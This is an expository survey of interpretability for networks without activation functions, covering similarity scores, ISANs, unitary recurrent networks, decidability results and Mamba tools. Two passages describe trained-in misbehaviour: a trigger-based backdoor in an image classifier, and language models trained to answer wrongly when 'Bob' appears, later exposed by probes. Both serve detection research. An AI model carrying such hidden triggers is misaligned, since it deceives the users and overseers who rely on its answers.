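When entire networks are polynomials, we can compare them using only their weights. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) defines a similarity score that reaches 1 only if one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's. The score gives a degree of similarity, unlike the equivalence test for weighted automata, which gives only a yes or no. Calculating it layer by layer avoids writing out the enormous polynomials.

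They tested the score on a backdoor, a hidden rule that only a special trigger activates. Partway through training a one-layer SVHN classifier, they began stamping a small black diamond on some images and labelling those images as 9s. The network then classified 96% of stamped images as 9s while still classifying ordinary images normally. To compare how well different methods detected the change, they measured how much more similar two saved versions of the network were when both came from the same side of the change than when they came from opposite sides. The difference was 0.09 when they compared outputs on clean images, 0.24 with the new score, and 0.43 when they applied the score to the output for 9 alone.

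The score is an average over random, normally distributed inputs. A score slightly below 1 could therefore hide a large disagreement on a few inputs, and inputs from real text may be very different from the random ones. The largest test so far is on a two-layer transformer with bilinear attention, where the score showed distinct stages of training that were less clear in other measures. The team has shown that the score can detect changes, but has done less to show which parts of a network cause them.

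### Eigenvectors and concepts

Even an exact decomposition may not produce concepts that people recognise. Eigenvectors have to be perpendicular, while the features of a language model often overlap. Because of the squaring, one eigenvector can also respond to two different patterns. In one of the digit classifiers, a single eigenvector for the digit 1 detects strokes slanting one way with its positive part and the other way with its negative part. Pearce and colleagues warn that an eigenvector is not guaranteed to have a single meaning, and suggest replacing eigenvectors with sparse features that need not be perpendicular.

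*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) takes a related approach, searching a language model's internal vectors for quadratic rather than linear features. The method recovers stable groups of directions, but the individual directions within a group can differ. Attribution can also remain difficult, because a stack of bilinear layers is a tensor network and Marzouk and colleagues' hardness result covers tensor networks in general. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey of the wider field, counts only three substantive works on interpretability.

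## Recurrent cells with no activation function and their results on syntax

A recurrent cell avoids the growing polynomials of stacked bilinear layers if each word only multiplies its state by a matrix. Foerster and colleagues designed such a cell to be easy to interpret and tested it on predicting text. Bernardy and Lappin tested their stricter version, the unitary recurrent network (URN), on brackets, crossing dependencies and English verbs.

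### Input-switched affine networks

The input-switched affine network (ISAN) of Foerster and colleagues updates its hidden state h by h' = W(x)h + b(x), with a separate matrix and vector for each character x. The version they analysed most closely has 216 hidden units and 27 matrices, one for each letter and one for the space.

Each character adds its vector b(x) to the state, and the matrices of the later characters then transform that vector. For example, suppose the state is a single number that starts at 0, the letter a adds 1, and the letter b doubles the state and then adds 3. The string "ab" then produces 5, of which 2 comes from the a and 3 from the b.

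```
string     state after each letter     contributions to the final state
aba             1,  5,  6                 a: 2     b: 3     a: 1
bba             3,  9, 10                 b: 6     b: 3     a: 1
```

The last two letters contribute 3 and 1 in both strings, whatever came before them. The first letter's contribution includes the doubling by the b that follows it. With many units, character s contributes

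U W(x_t) ⋯ W(x_{s+1}) b(x_s)

to the scores of the possible next characters after character t, where U is the readout matrix. Together with a term for the starting state and a constant from the readout, these contributions add up exactly to the scores.

The sum is exact, but how credit is divided between the letters is still a convention. In the string ab, the final state is 5, of which a gets 2 and b gets 3. Without b, the state would be 1, so b makes a difference of 4. The formula assigns the effect of the doubling entirely to a, whereas SHAP would split it equally, giving 1.5 to a and 3.5 to b.

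Foerster and colleagues used the contributions to explain individual predictions, adding up those of a word's letters to get the contribution of the whole word. After "annual reve", the next letter could be the n of "revenue" or the r of "reverse". The letters "reve" alone make r more likely, but adding the contribution of "annual" makes n more likely. In another example, "was" and "higher" contribute strongly to predicting the letters of "than".

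The contributions also show how far back the network's memory reaches. Their average size falls quickly over the first ten or so characters and more slowly after that. When the team kept only the most recent contributions, predictions improved rapidly as the history grew to about ten characters, then levelled off. Ten characters is about two words, so the ISAN's good score on Text8 is little evidence that it can handle long-distance syntax.

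Because an ISAN has no activation functions, Foerster and colleagues could also change the coordinates of its state and so explain a small network completely. They trained an ISAN with 35 units to track how deeply two types of bracket were nested, up to a depth of 5, and to report each depth one step late. In suitable coordinates, each depth is a single 1 in a row of six positions. An opening bracket moves the 1 up one position, unless it is already at the top, and a closing bracket moves it down. A second copy of the rows holds the previous depths for the delayed output. The two copies take up 24 dimensions, and the other 11 have no noticeable effect.

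The ISAN's performance depends on the number of symbols. The table gives its error in bits per symbol, where lower is better. For the second row, the team treated each pair of characters in Text8 as one symbol. The Billion Word Benchmark is a much larger collection of text.

| Task | ISAN | LSTM | Parameters (ISAN, LSTM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text8, single characters | 1.58 | 1.59 | 1.3 million each |
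| Text8, character pairs | 3.55 | 3.40 | 1.3 million each |
| Billion Word Benchmark | 1.36 | 1.10 | 41 million, 44 million |

An ISAN needs a full matrix for every symbol, while an LSTM uses the same matrices for all of them. With 729 character pairs as symbols, 1.3 million parameters allow only about 40 hidden units, compared with 216 for single characters. A vocabulary of 50,000 words would allow far fewer. Having a separate matrix for each symbol does save computation, because each step uses only one. The network can also store the combined matrix and vector for a common word and process the whole word in a single step.

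### From a word to a rotation

The URN leaves out the vector b(x) and requires every word's matrix to be orthogonal. A matrix Q is orthogonal if QᵀQ = I, where Qᵀ is its transpose (rows and columns swapped) and I is the identity matrix. Adjusting the matrix's entries directly during training would usually make it no longer orthogonal, so Bernardy and Lappin construct each matrix indirectly, following a method that Stephanie Hyland and Gunnar Rätsch published in 2017.

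The network stores a list of numbers for each word. It writes them above the diagonal of a square matrix S, writes their negatives in the mirror-image positions below, and puts zeros on the diagonal. This makes S skew-symmetric, meaning that Sᵀ = −S. The word's matrix is the exponential of S:

Q = e^S = I + S + S²/2 + S³/6 + …

The transpose of e^S is e^(−S), and e^(−S) times e^S is I. Q is therefore orthogonal whatever numbers the list contains, so training can change them freely.

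In two dimensions, the list has a single number θ (up to its sign), and the matrix is a rotation by that angle:

```
S = ( 0  -θ )          Q = e^S = ( cos θ   -sin θ )
    ( θ   0 )                    ( sin θ    cos θ )
```

This follows from the series because S² = −θ²I. The terms with even powers of S add up to cos θ on the diagonal, and those with odd powers add up to sin θ off the diagonal.

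Suppose that one word rotates the state by 60° and the next rotates it by 30°. The phrase's matrix is the product of theirs, which is a rotation by 90°:

```
second word              first word               phrase
( 0.87  -0.50 )    ×    ( 0.50  -0.87 )    =    ( 0  -1 )
( 0.50   0.87 )         ( 0.87   0.50 )         ( 1   0 )
```

The phrase takes the state (1, 0) to (0, 1) and the state (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.8, 0.6). The inner product of the two states, which we get by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, is 0.6 before and after. Any orthogonal matrix Q preserves the inner product of any states h and s, because (Qh)·(Qs) = hᵀQᵀQs = h·s. Lengths and distances depend only on inner products, so they don't change either.

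The order of the words can affect the result in three dimensions, but not in two. Suppose the word a rotates the first axis onto the second, and b rotates the second axis onto the third. Starting from (1, 0, 0), the phrase "a b" ends at (0, 0, 1), but "b a" ends at (0, 1, 0), because b has no effect on the first axis. For the same reason, we can't combine two words by adding their S matrices. The exponential of a sum equals the product of the exponentials only in special cases, such as when the order of the words doesn't matter.

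When the number of dimensions n is even, every URN matrix consists of rotations in n/2 perpendicular planes, each by its own angle. For 50 dimensions, the full list has 1,225 numbers per word, or over 61 million for a vocabulary of 50,000. Bernardy and Lappin often shorten it by allowing non-zero entries only in the first three rows and columns of S. Each word then has 144 numbers and rotates vectors in at most three planes, although the combined matrix for a phrase can rotate them in more planes.

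Transposing a word's matrix gives the rotation that reverses the word's effect on the state. Bernardy and Lappin conclude that a URN loses no information as it processes text. This is true in the sense that anyone who knows the final state and the words can recover the starting state. But the state is not a complete record of the text, because different texts can lead to the same state, and the URN's success with brackets depends on their doing so.

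### Gradients and activation functions

The URN takes its name from *Unitary Evolution Recurrent Neural Networks* (Arjovsky, Shah and Bengio, 2015), but the designs differ considerably. The 2015 cell is h' = φ(Wh + Vx). It uses the same unitary matrix W at every step (unitary matrices are the complex-number version of orthogonal ones) and adds a vector for the input. The activation function φ is a modified ReLU, which either sets each complex number to zero or changes its size but not its angle. Without φ, this would be a fixed-matrix cell, which is much weaker than one with a matrix for every word. The URN is much closer to the ISAN, which Bernardy and Lappin don't cite.

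Arjovsky and colleagues were trying to make recurrent networks easier to train. A network learns from an early word through the gradient, which measures how a small change to an early state would change the error at the end. Each step back through the text multiplies the gradient by the transpose of the recurrent matrix and by the slope of the activation function. If these factors keep shrinking the gradient, it vanishes and the network learns nothing from the early word. If they keep enlarging it, it explodes and training becomes unstable.

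A recurrent cell with no activation function can still have vanishing or exploding gradients. In the linear cell h' = 0.9h + x, the gradient shrinks to 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5% of its original size, after 50 steps back. With a factor of 1.1, it grows 117-fold. Bernardy and Lappin are therefore wrong to write in the chapter *Unitary Recurrent Networks* that these problems are "caused by the presence of non-linear activation functions", and to add in a footnote that no linear model has them. The review *Recent Advances in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) attributes both problems to eigenvalues of the recurrent matrix whose magnitude is not one. *Full-Capacity Unitary Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) notes that using the same matrix repeatedly can magnify any instability.

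Activation functions can make gradients vanish too. The slope of tanh is below 1 everywhere except at zero, and the slope of the sigmoid is never more than ¼. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that the gradient cannot explode if the matrices are orthogonal and the slope never exceeds 1, as with a ReLU. It can still vanish, and after 100 training iterations on one task, their own network's gradients were shrinking as they went back through the sequence, though much less than those of the other networks. A URN preserves the gradient's length exactly at every step, which requires both orthogonal matrices and no activation function.

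Preserving gradients helped most when the task required a long memory. Arjovsky and colleagues trained networks to repeat ten symbols after a long run of blanks. Their own network did this perfectly after a delay of 500 steps, while an LSTM did no better than a network with no memory once the delay reached 200. When the networks read handwritten digits one pixel at a time, the LSTM recognised them more accurately with the pixels in their normal order (98.2% against 95.1%), but less accurately when the pixels were shuffled in a fixed way (88% against 91.4%). Shuffling puts neighbouring pixels far apart in the sequence, so the task requires a longer memory.

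Never forgetting may also be a drawback. *Recent Advances in Recurrent Neural Networks* mentions the objection that a unitary network's output could depend equally on all inputs, however old, and that the network would waste memory on redundant information. An LSTM can close its forget gate to discard information that is no longer useful, but a URN can only rotate its state.

### Reading a word's matrix

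Bernardy and Lappin analyse a trained URN by taking measurements from its matrices, without running it on any text. The first measurement is a word's average effect, described earlier as the squared distance between the word's matrix and the identity matrix. Their tables leave out the division by the number of dimensions, so a rotation by an angle θ in one plane contributes 4(1 − cos θ), which reaches its maximum of 8 at 180°. A word that rotates the state in only three planes can therefore have an effect of at most 24.

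This measure treats all directions in the state space as equally important, so Bernardy and Lappin also list a word's rotation angles, which they call its signature. Two words with the same angles can still have quite different effects because they rotate different planes, so they also compare the planes, with a score that runs from 0 for perpendicular planes to 2 for identical ones.

They compare two words directly using the squared distance between the words' matrices, ‖P − Q‖². Dividing this by the number of dimensions gives the average squared distance between the states that the two words would produce from the same random starting state of length 1. Phrases also have matrices, so the same formula can compare a word with a phrase.

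The chapter adds a projection onto the directions that the readout uses. In a task with two possible answers, this reduces a word's 50-by-50 matrix to a 2-by-2 matrix that describes the word's direct influence on the prediction. If the smaller matrix is close to the identity, the word has little effect on the prediction by itself, but it may still matter in combination with other words.

### Matching brackets

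The bracket task isolates one aspect of syntax, which is that a word can determine the form of another much later in the sentence, with a complete phrase in between. The strings contain five types of bracket, correctly nested, as in "{([])}<>". Before each closing bracket, the network must rank the correct type above the other four, so random guessing is 20% accurate. An agreement attractor is an opening bracket of the wrong type between the two brackets of a pair, such as the "(" in "{()}".

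*Can Recurrent Neural Networks Learn Nested Recursion?* (Bernardy, 2018) had already tested LSTMs and GRUs on a similar task. Bernardy trained them on strings of up to ten brackets. On longer strings nested no more deeply than those in training, the LSTM's accuracy never fell below 88%, while the GRU was barely better than chance at the eighteenth and last bracket. On deeper strings, standard networks did much better than chance but were far from perfect. A special-purpose cell with a built-in stack made no mistakes.

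Bernardy and Lappin compared three networks without activation functions: a URN with 50 units, a version with shortened lists, and a network that was free to use any matrices. They trained them on 102,400 strings of 20 brackets nested at most three deep, and tested them on 5,120 strings of the same length nested up to ten deep. The unrestricted network's accuracy fell steadily as the number of attractors increased, while the URN's rose. The URN's loss on new strings was also lower, at 1.472 against 1.529.

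An unrestricted network could use orthogonal matrices, so it can express everything the URN can. It did worse because training did not find those matrices. This is further evidence that removing activation functions is not enough for good long-distance memory.

The effects of the matrices show how the URN solves the task. In the version with shortened lists, each bracket on its own has an effect between 13.98 and 14.85, about the same as three rotations by 100°. But each matching pair, such as "()", has an effect of only 0.06 or 0.07, so the closing bracket almost exactly undoes the rotation of the opening one. The network's state after "([]" is therefore nearly the same as after "(" alone, and it can choose the closing bracket as if the inner pair were absent.

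This also explains why accuracy rises with the number of attractors. In a string of 20 brackets, a pair with nine attractors must enclose everything else. When it closes, all the inner pairs have cancelled out, and the state is close to one of only five possibilities. A pair with no attractors may lie inside several brackets that are still open, so the readout has to identify the latest of many rotations. The number of attractors measures how much completed material the network has to ignore, which is easy for a URN, while keeping track of many open brackets is harder.

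The cancellation is not perfect, and the strings were too short to test how much that matters. If the whole effect of 0.06 came from one plane, it would be a rotation of about 10°. Nine pairs in a row, the most that can fit inside another pair in these strings, would rotate the state in that plane by about 90°, and eighteen would rotate it by about 180°. The errors may be smaller, since they could be spread over several planes.

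In *Assessing the Unitary RNN as an End-to-End Compositional Model of Syntax*, Bernardy and Lappin compared URNs with LSTMs of 8, 16 and 32 units. The LSTMs predicted closing brackets very well for adjacent pairs and did worst with three or four attractors. At each size, the URN's highest error for any number of attractors was lower than the LSTM's. The 32-unit networks had almost the same number of parameters (6,348 for the URN and 6,300 for the LSTM), and the smaller URNs had fewer than LSTMs of the same size. However, the LSTMs had a lower loss on the test strings, which measures predictions for the whole string, including the opening brackets.

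### Crossing dependencies

In the same paper, Bernardy and Lappin tested both networks on strings of the form aᵐbⁿcᵐdⁿ, which have as many c's as a's and as many d's as b's. These dependencies cross, like those between certain verbs and their objects in Swiss German, instead of nesting, and no context-free grammar generates exactly this set of strings. The networks trained on strings with m + n below 8, and the test included strings with m + n below 10. A string counted as correct only if every symbol the network predicted was a possible continuation.

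The LSTMs and URNs both learned the training strings well but made mistakes on longer ones, and the LSTMs did better overall at the lengths they hadn't seen. Adding units made the URNs better but the LSTMs worse, which Bernardy and Lappin attribute to overfitting. The LSTMs again had more parameters at each size, for example 7,314 against 5,290 at 32 units.

The best networks had an average error below 10% on the test set, but this figure overstates their success. The formula allows at most 36 different strings with m + n below 8 and 55 with m + n below 10. The 51,200 training strings are therefore the same few strings repeated many times. Most of the test strings also occur in training, so only the results for the two new lengths test generalisation.

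Bernardy and Lappin emphasise that the URNs made fewer errors than the LSTMs at the same training loss. For example, the 32-unit URN had an error rate below 40% while its training loss was still as high as 1. They take this as a sign that URNs are biased towards the pattern. They may be right, but matching networks by loss compares them at different stages of training. The LSTMs went on to reach lower losses and, at the new lengths, lower error rates.

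### Subject-verb agreement in English

The most important test, which Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg devised in 2016, used real sentences. The network reads the beginning of a sentence, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. Here "cabinet" is an attractor, a noun between the subject and the verb that differs from the subject in number. More than 70% of the verbs in the training data have the same number, so a network can reach that accuracy by always predicting it, without learning any syntax.

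Bernardy and Lappin trained their URN on 90% of a set of 1.7 million Wikipedia sentences. It had 50 units and used the shortened lists. In May 2022 they reported error rates well under 1%, with no loss of accuracy on sentences with as many as twelve attractors. This would have been better than the LSTM of Linzen and colleagues, whose accuracy fell steadily as the number of attractors rose to four. *Unitary Matrices As Compositional Word Embeddings* (Bernardy and Lappin, 2022), a workshop abstract from the same month, repeated the result.

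Bernardy and Lappin explain in a footnote to their 2023 chapter that the result was wrong because they had made an error in handling the training set. They describe the URN's performance in the corrected experiment as "unimpressive". It does worse than the LSTM, and its accuracy falls as the number of attractors increases.

The chapter was only partly corrected. Its discussion of agreement still repeats the 2022 paper's claim that URNs "can surpass state of the art results for this kind of task", which is the opposite of what the corrected experiment found.

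The corrected comparison isn't a thorough test of the design either. Bernardy and Lappin did not tune the URN, and they gave no results for a full URN on English. They also compared their results with Linzen and colleagues' published LSTM results instead of training their own LSTM on the same split of the data. A tuned or full URN might do better, but the experiment doesn't support the view that a network will track agreement well because it cannot forget.

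The chapter also analyses the URN's matrices for English words. The full stop has an average effect of 0.22 and "the" has 1.44, whereas "is" has 6.38, "which" has 7.75 and the comma has 8.35. Words that matter for agreement tend to have larger effects, but the measure doesn't fully separate them from other words, since "in" and "have" both have an average effect of 4.62. The projection onto the readout distinguishes these two. Its main entry, which would be 1 for a word with no direct influence on the prediction, is 0.94 for "in" and 0.78 for "have".

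Phrases show the benefit of having a matrix for every string of words:

| Phrase | Average effect | Main entry of the projection |
|---|---|---|
| the key | 4.34 | 0.94 |
| the keys | 5.32 | 0.46 |
| the keys to the cabinet | 11.85 | 0.46 |

Adding "to the cabinet" more than doubles the phrase's effect on the state as a whole but does not change the phrase's main influence on the prediction. We would expect this if the attractor rotated the state mostly in directions that do not affect the readout. The singular phrase has little direct influence, probably because the network predicts a singular verb by default.

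The distances between nouns also reflect grammatical number more than meaning. Among five common nouns and their plurals, the average distance is 6.1 between two nouns of the same number and 9.3 between a singular and a plural. "Family" is closer to "world" (5.17) than to "families" (8.82). Bernardy and Lappin separate the two groups at a distance of 7.5, which misclassifies only 3 of the 45 pairs.

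The word effects and noun distances in the chapter match those in the 2022 paper to the last digit. If correcting the training set meant retraining the network, its matrices should have changed. The tables may therefore describe the network trained on the faulty data rather than the one whose accuracy the chapter reports.

### Replications and later designs

No one seems to have independently replicated the URN experiments. Bernardy and Lappin got much worse results when they built their orthogonal matrices by two methods that take less computation, one of them from Arjovsky and colleagues, and they suggest that those methods may need the ReLU that the URN leaves out. All their networks are also very small, and they did not train a URN to predict ordinary English text. The ISAN's result on the Billion Word Benchmark is a better guide to how a recurrent network with no activation function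 does on that task, though the ISAN's matrices were not orthogonal.

Later work has built on the cell more than on the experiments. Ebrahimi and Memisevic (2025), in *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied cells of the form h' = A(x)h, where A(x) is a linear function of the input and no vector is added. They proved that such a cell can simulate any finite-state machine, and found that these cells learn state tracking well but need very many parameters.

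They also found that added vectors made learning harder, whereas Foerster and colleagues had included theirs because they stabilised training and made the network easier to analyse. The tasks were different, so both findings may be right. Leaving the vectors out also lets a network rescale its state whenever it gets too large or too small without changing the state's direction, because doubling the state then doubles every later state. Rescaling keeps the state stable even if the matrices are not orthogonal.

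Ebrahimi and Memisevic also studied orthogonal matrices that all rotate the same planes. These can only handle tasks where the order of the inputs doesn't matter. A URN doesn't have this restriction because each word can rotate different planes.

Designers of larger linear RNNs have arrived at similar matrices. According to *M$^2$RNN* (2026), one team increased what these networks can track by multiplying several Householder matrices. The basic Householder matrix is a reflection, which is orthogonal, and the product of two reflections is a rotation.

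In *Deep Sequence Modeling with Quantum Dynamics*, Nebli, Saadatdoorabi and Yam (2026) proposed a language model that stays closer to the unitary idea. They point out that the input usually only shifts the state in earlier unitary networks. In their model, the input controls the rotation, as in the URN. They also replace the softmax readout with a rule from quantum mechanics, in which a word's probability is the squared magnitude of the inner product between the state and that word's vector. Their main theorem describes a family of disambiguation tasks that a complex N-dimensional state can solve with this readout. Under certain conditions, a real orthogonal network with a softmax readout needs on the order of N² dimensions for the same tasks.

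Their full model gives up the property that Bernardy and Lappin valued most. A neural network computes each rotation from both the current word and the current state, so the same word can rotate different states in different ways. Every step still preserves length, but a word no longer has a fixed matrix, and neither does a phrase. (The proof of the theorem covers only a simpler version, in which the rotation does not depend on the state.)

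## Whether a linear network is thereby easy to understand

Bernardy and Lappin call URNs "fully transparent" because a URN combines words only by multiplying matrices. But a network without activation functions need not be transparent, even if activation functions do make networks opaque. "Transparent" could mean that we can write the computation down, that an algorithm can answer questions about it, or that a person can explain it. The first doesn't guarantee the other two. A URN's scores for a ten-word text are always a readout matrix times ten word matrices times a starting state, whether the network has learned English grammar or still has random weights.

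Foerster and colleagues trained two ISANs with equally simple formulas but could completely explain only the smaller one, which had learned a simple rule about brackets.

### Lipton's argument

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) questioned the common claim that linear models are easier to interpret than deep networks. Lipton distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. The third kind, algorithmic transparency, concerns training, for instance whether we can prove that training will reach a unique solution.

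A linear model with thousands of inputs is not simulatable, and a small neural network may be easier to follow. A linear model also stops being decomposable if its inputs are heavily processed, and it often needs such inputs to match a deep network that takes raw data. Even a weight on a familiar input can mislead. Lipton's example is the weight of vaccination in a model of flu risk. Suppose vaccination lowers the risk from 25% to 20% for old people and from 10% to 5% for young people, and 80% of the old but only 20% of the young are vaccinated. With equal numbers of old and young people, a linear model that includes age gives vaccination a weight of −5 percentage points. Without age, the weight is +4 points, because 17% of vaccinated people and 13% of unvaccinated people get the flu.

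A URN with 50 units and a vocabulary of 50,000 words has 125 million matrix entries, too many for anyone to grasp at once. Its inputs are ordinary words, but its state is a list of 50 numbers whose roles were learned in training and have not been labelled.

Lipton grants that linear models have algorithmic transparency, but linear recurrent cells don't have it. Their output depends on products of trained matrices, so the usual proof that training a linear model finds a unique solution doesn't apply. In the bracket experiment, training failed to find the orthogonal matrices that the unrestricted network could have used. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses Lipton's three terms, but takes algorithmic transparency to mean that the mathematical process from input to output can be examined. By that standard, an LSTM is transparent too if we have its weights.

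### The choice of coordinates

We can rewrite the state of a linear cell in different coordinates without changing any output. If the new state is Ph, where P is any invertible matrix, each word's matrix A becomes PAP⁻¹, and the readout undoes P at the end. For example, the automaton that counts the letter a keeps the count in the second entry of its state. Another automaton keeps the sum of those two entries, and the first entry plus twice the second:

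```
string      original state     rewritten state
empty           (1, 0)             (1, 1)
a               (1, 1)             (2, 3)
aa              (1, 2)             (3, 5)
aaa             (1, 3)             (4, 7)

matrix for a    ( 1  1 )           (  3   4 )
                ( 0  1 )           ( -1  -1 )
```

The rewritten automaton gives the same outputs because it gets the count by subtracting the first entry from the second. But neither entry is the count, and the automaton's matrix for the letter a hardly looks like counting. By Kiefer's theorem, minimal automata are unique up to a change of coordinates, so we can choose the coordinates, and a poor choice can hide a simple rule.

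Some measurements also depend on this choice. The squared distance between the matrix for a and the identity matrix is 1 in the original automaton and 25 in the rewritten one. URNs avoid this problem because an orthogonal matrix's distance from the identity depends only on its rotation angles, which are the same in any coordinates. But a measure that doesn't depend on coordinates can still explain little, as when "in" and "have" get the same average effect.

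An LSTM's coordinates can be changed less freely because of its activation functions, so it makes more sense to look for single units with a clear role in LSTMs, like the ones that Lakretz and colleagues found. Mamba's recurrence has no activation function, but its matrices are diagonal, and most changes of coordinates would make them non-diagonal. Its coordinates are therefore less arbitrary than a URN's.

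### Measuring interpretability by computing time

The best reply to Lipton is to define interpretability by how hard it is to answer questions about a model. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares ReLU networks with perceptrons, which test a single weighted sum of the inputs against a threshold. All inputs and outputs are binary.

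| Question | Perceptron | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change the output? | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do these inputs settle the output, whatever the others are? | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Can some set of at most k inputs settle the output? | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete (thought to be harder still) |
| How many ways of filling in the missing inputs give a yes? | #P-complete | #P-complete |

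The first three questions are easy for a perceptron because its inputs don't interact. Suppose a perceptron outputs yes when 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ is at least 4, and all three inputs are 1. We fix the inputs with the largest weights first. Fixing x₁ guarantees a sum of only 3, but fixing both x₁ and x₂ guarantees 5, so those two inputs determine the output.

This supports the common belief about linear models, but only for certain questions. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one, since most definitions refer to what people can understand. Even by their definition, some questions about linear models are hard. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) shows that checking whether a set of input features determines a perceptron's output for every input, rather than for one given input, is coNP-complete. According to *What makes an Ensemble (Un)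 Interpretable?* (2025), the first three questions in the table are also harder to answer for several linear models combined than for one.

In a recurrent cell, a word's effect on the score depends on the words around it, so we can't find the best string just by taking the largest weights first. For some probabilistic automata, finding the best string of limited length is NP-complete, and the problem is even harder with no limit on length.

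### Questions with a threshold

A probabilistic automaton is a weighted automaton whose matrices contain probabilities, with each row adding up to 1. Its output is the probability that it accepts the input string. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) gives three proofs that no algorithm can decide, for every such automaton, whether it accepts some string with probability above a threshold λ. The result holds for any fixed λ between 0 and 1, and also if the probability only has to be at least λ. Many papers credit the result to a 1971 book by Azaria Paz, but Rote traces it to a 1969 paper by Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda, whom Paz acknowledged.

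The problem is already undecidable with nine states and five symbols. It remains undecidable even if we know in advance that either some string has a probability very close to 1 or every string has a probability very close to 0, so the difficulty doesn't come from near-ties.

Equivalence is decidable for the same automata because any linear combination of zeros is zero, so checking a few short strings can be enough to cover all longer ones. This doesn't work for thresholds. Suppose the row for "aa" is twice the row for "a" minus the row for the empty string, as in the counting example. If the output is 0.1 for the empty string and 0.4 for "a", it is 0.7 for "aa". The outputs for the two shorter strings are below a threshold of ½, but the output for "aa" is above it.

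No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary input-dependent linear cell with a yes-or-no readout ever outputs yes, because probabilistic automata are such cells and the question is already undecidable for them. Chen and colleagues' result about strings above a threshold shows that ReLU networks have a similar problem. Removing the activation functions therefore does not make this kind of question decidable in general.

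Requiring the matrices to preserve length makes it possible to decide whether an output can pass a threshold, but only if the inequality is strict. Blondel, Jeandel and colleagues (2005), in *Decidable and Undecidable Problems about Quantum Automata*, studied automata that have a unitary matrix for each symbol, like a URN. The output is the squared length of one part of the final state. They proved that an algorithm can decide whether some string has an output strictly above a threshold, but no algorithm can decide whether some string has an output at or above it. The same is true for "strictly below" and "at or below".

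A single rotation shows why equality matters. Suppose each a rotates the state by the angle whose cosine is 3/5 (about 53.13°), and the output is the square of the state's first entry. Starting from (1, 0), the output is 0.36 after one a, 0.006 after five and 0.0004 after 22. It gets arbitrarily close to 0 but never reaches it, because no number of these rotations adds up to an exact quarter or three-quarter turn.

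With only one rotation, we can easily rule out an output of exactly 0. But Blondel and colleagues represented strings using two such rotations about different axes, so that different strings always give different rotations. They then built automata whose output is 0 exactly when two strings match. Deciding whether such an automaton ever outputs 0 would solve Post's correspondence problem, which is undecidable. In that problem, we are given a list of pairs of strings and must decide whether we can line up some of the pairs, with repeats allowed, so that the first strings and the second strings spell the same text.

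If the output exceeds a strict threshold at a limit of reachable rotations, it also exceeds the threshold at some rotation that a string actually reaches. The set of these limits is the solution set of a system of polynomial equations, and a known algorithm can decide whether the output exceeds the threshold anywhere on it. The proof gives no bound on the running time. The argument would also work for a URN's linear scores if the matrix entries were rational or at least algebraic, but the entries of matrices built with an exponential generally aren't.

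### Mamba rewritten as attention

Researchers have studied the interpretability of linear recurrences mostly in Mamba. Each Mamba layer mixes every token with the three before it, applies an activation function, passes the result through an input-dependent linear cell, and multiplies the output by a gate.

The recurrence itself is easy to unroll. If the cell updates its state by h(t) = A(t)h(t−1) + b(t)x(t) and its output is c(t)·h(t), an earlier input x(s) contributes

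c(t) · A(t) ⋯ A(s+1) b(s) x(s)

to the output at step t. The number that multiplies x(s) plays the role of an attention weight. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, plotted these weights for a small Mamba language model and compared them with the attention weights of a transformer of similar size. The two looked alike, and in both models the deeper layers captured links between distant words. However, the plots show only the rescaled absolute values of Mamba's weights. This hides a real difference, since Mamba's weights can be negative and needn't add up to 1.

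*Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) extends the method to whole layers of Mamba and other models, including their activation functions, gates and normalisation. Like Golden's matrices for transformers, the resulting weights depend on the text, so they don't show what would happen if a word changed. Self-attention is also a linear operator whose matrix depends on the input, as *Differential Mamba* (2025) notes, so rewriting Mamba in this form makes it only about as readable as a transformer.

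Methods that trace a prediction back through the network also have difficulties. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) describes earlier work that attributed these difficulties in Mamba to its activation function, its gate and its input-dependent recurrence, which is linear in the state.

### Transformer tools applied to Mamba

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, found that several tools built for transformers worked on Mamba with little change. In one test, they trained models to answer questions wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared. They then trained linear probes on easy questions with "Alice" and used them to recover the correct answers to hard questions with "Bob". On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, six kinds of probe scored between 0.71 and 0.78 on Mamba and between 0.52 and 0.75 on a similar transformer.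 Methods for detecting "Bob" questions did slightly worse on Mamba.

These probes read the residual stream, which Mamba and transformers both have, so we learn little about the recurrence from them. In another experiment, Paulo and colleagues added a vector directly to the recurrent state to change a model's behaviour, for example to make RWKV, another linear RNN, tell a story in French. This worked, but combining it with the usual method of adding a vector to the residual stream only slightly increased the effect.

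Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, compared how Mamba and Pythia, both with 2.8 billion parameters, recall facts. They ran each model on a prompt like "Michael Jordan professionally played", then copied internal vectors from that run into a run about Pelé. In both models, the vectors that best restored the answer "basketball" were at the end of the subject's name in the early and middle layers, and at the end of the prompt in later layers. They could also insert a false fact into Mamba by slightly changing a single matrix.

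Mamba's linear recurrence didn't make its recall of facts more linear overall than Pythia's. For each type of fact, researchers replaced each model's computation from the subject's vector to the answer with an affine map. The map recovered more than half of the facts for 10 of 26 types in Mamba and 11 of 26 in Pythia.

One experiment was harder to run on Mamba than on a transformer, where researchers can block the flow of information from one token to another by removing a single attention weight. Sharma and colleagues couldn't easily do this in Mamba, partly because each layer mixes neighbouring tokens and applies an activation function before the recurrence. Instead, they had to block a token's information from reaching any later token.

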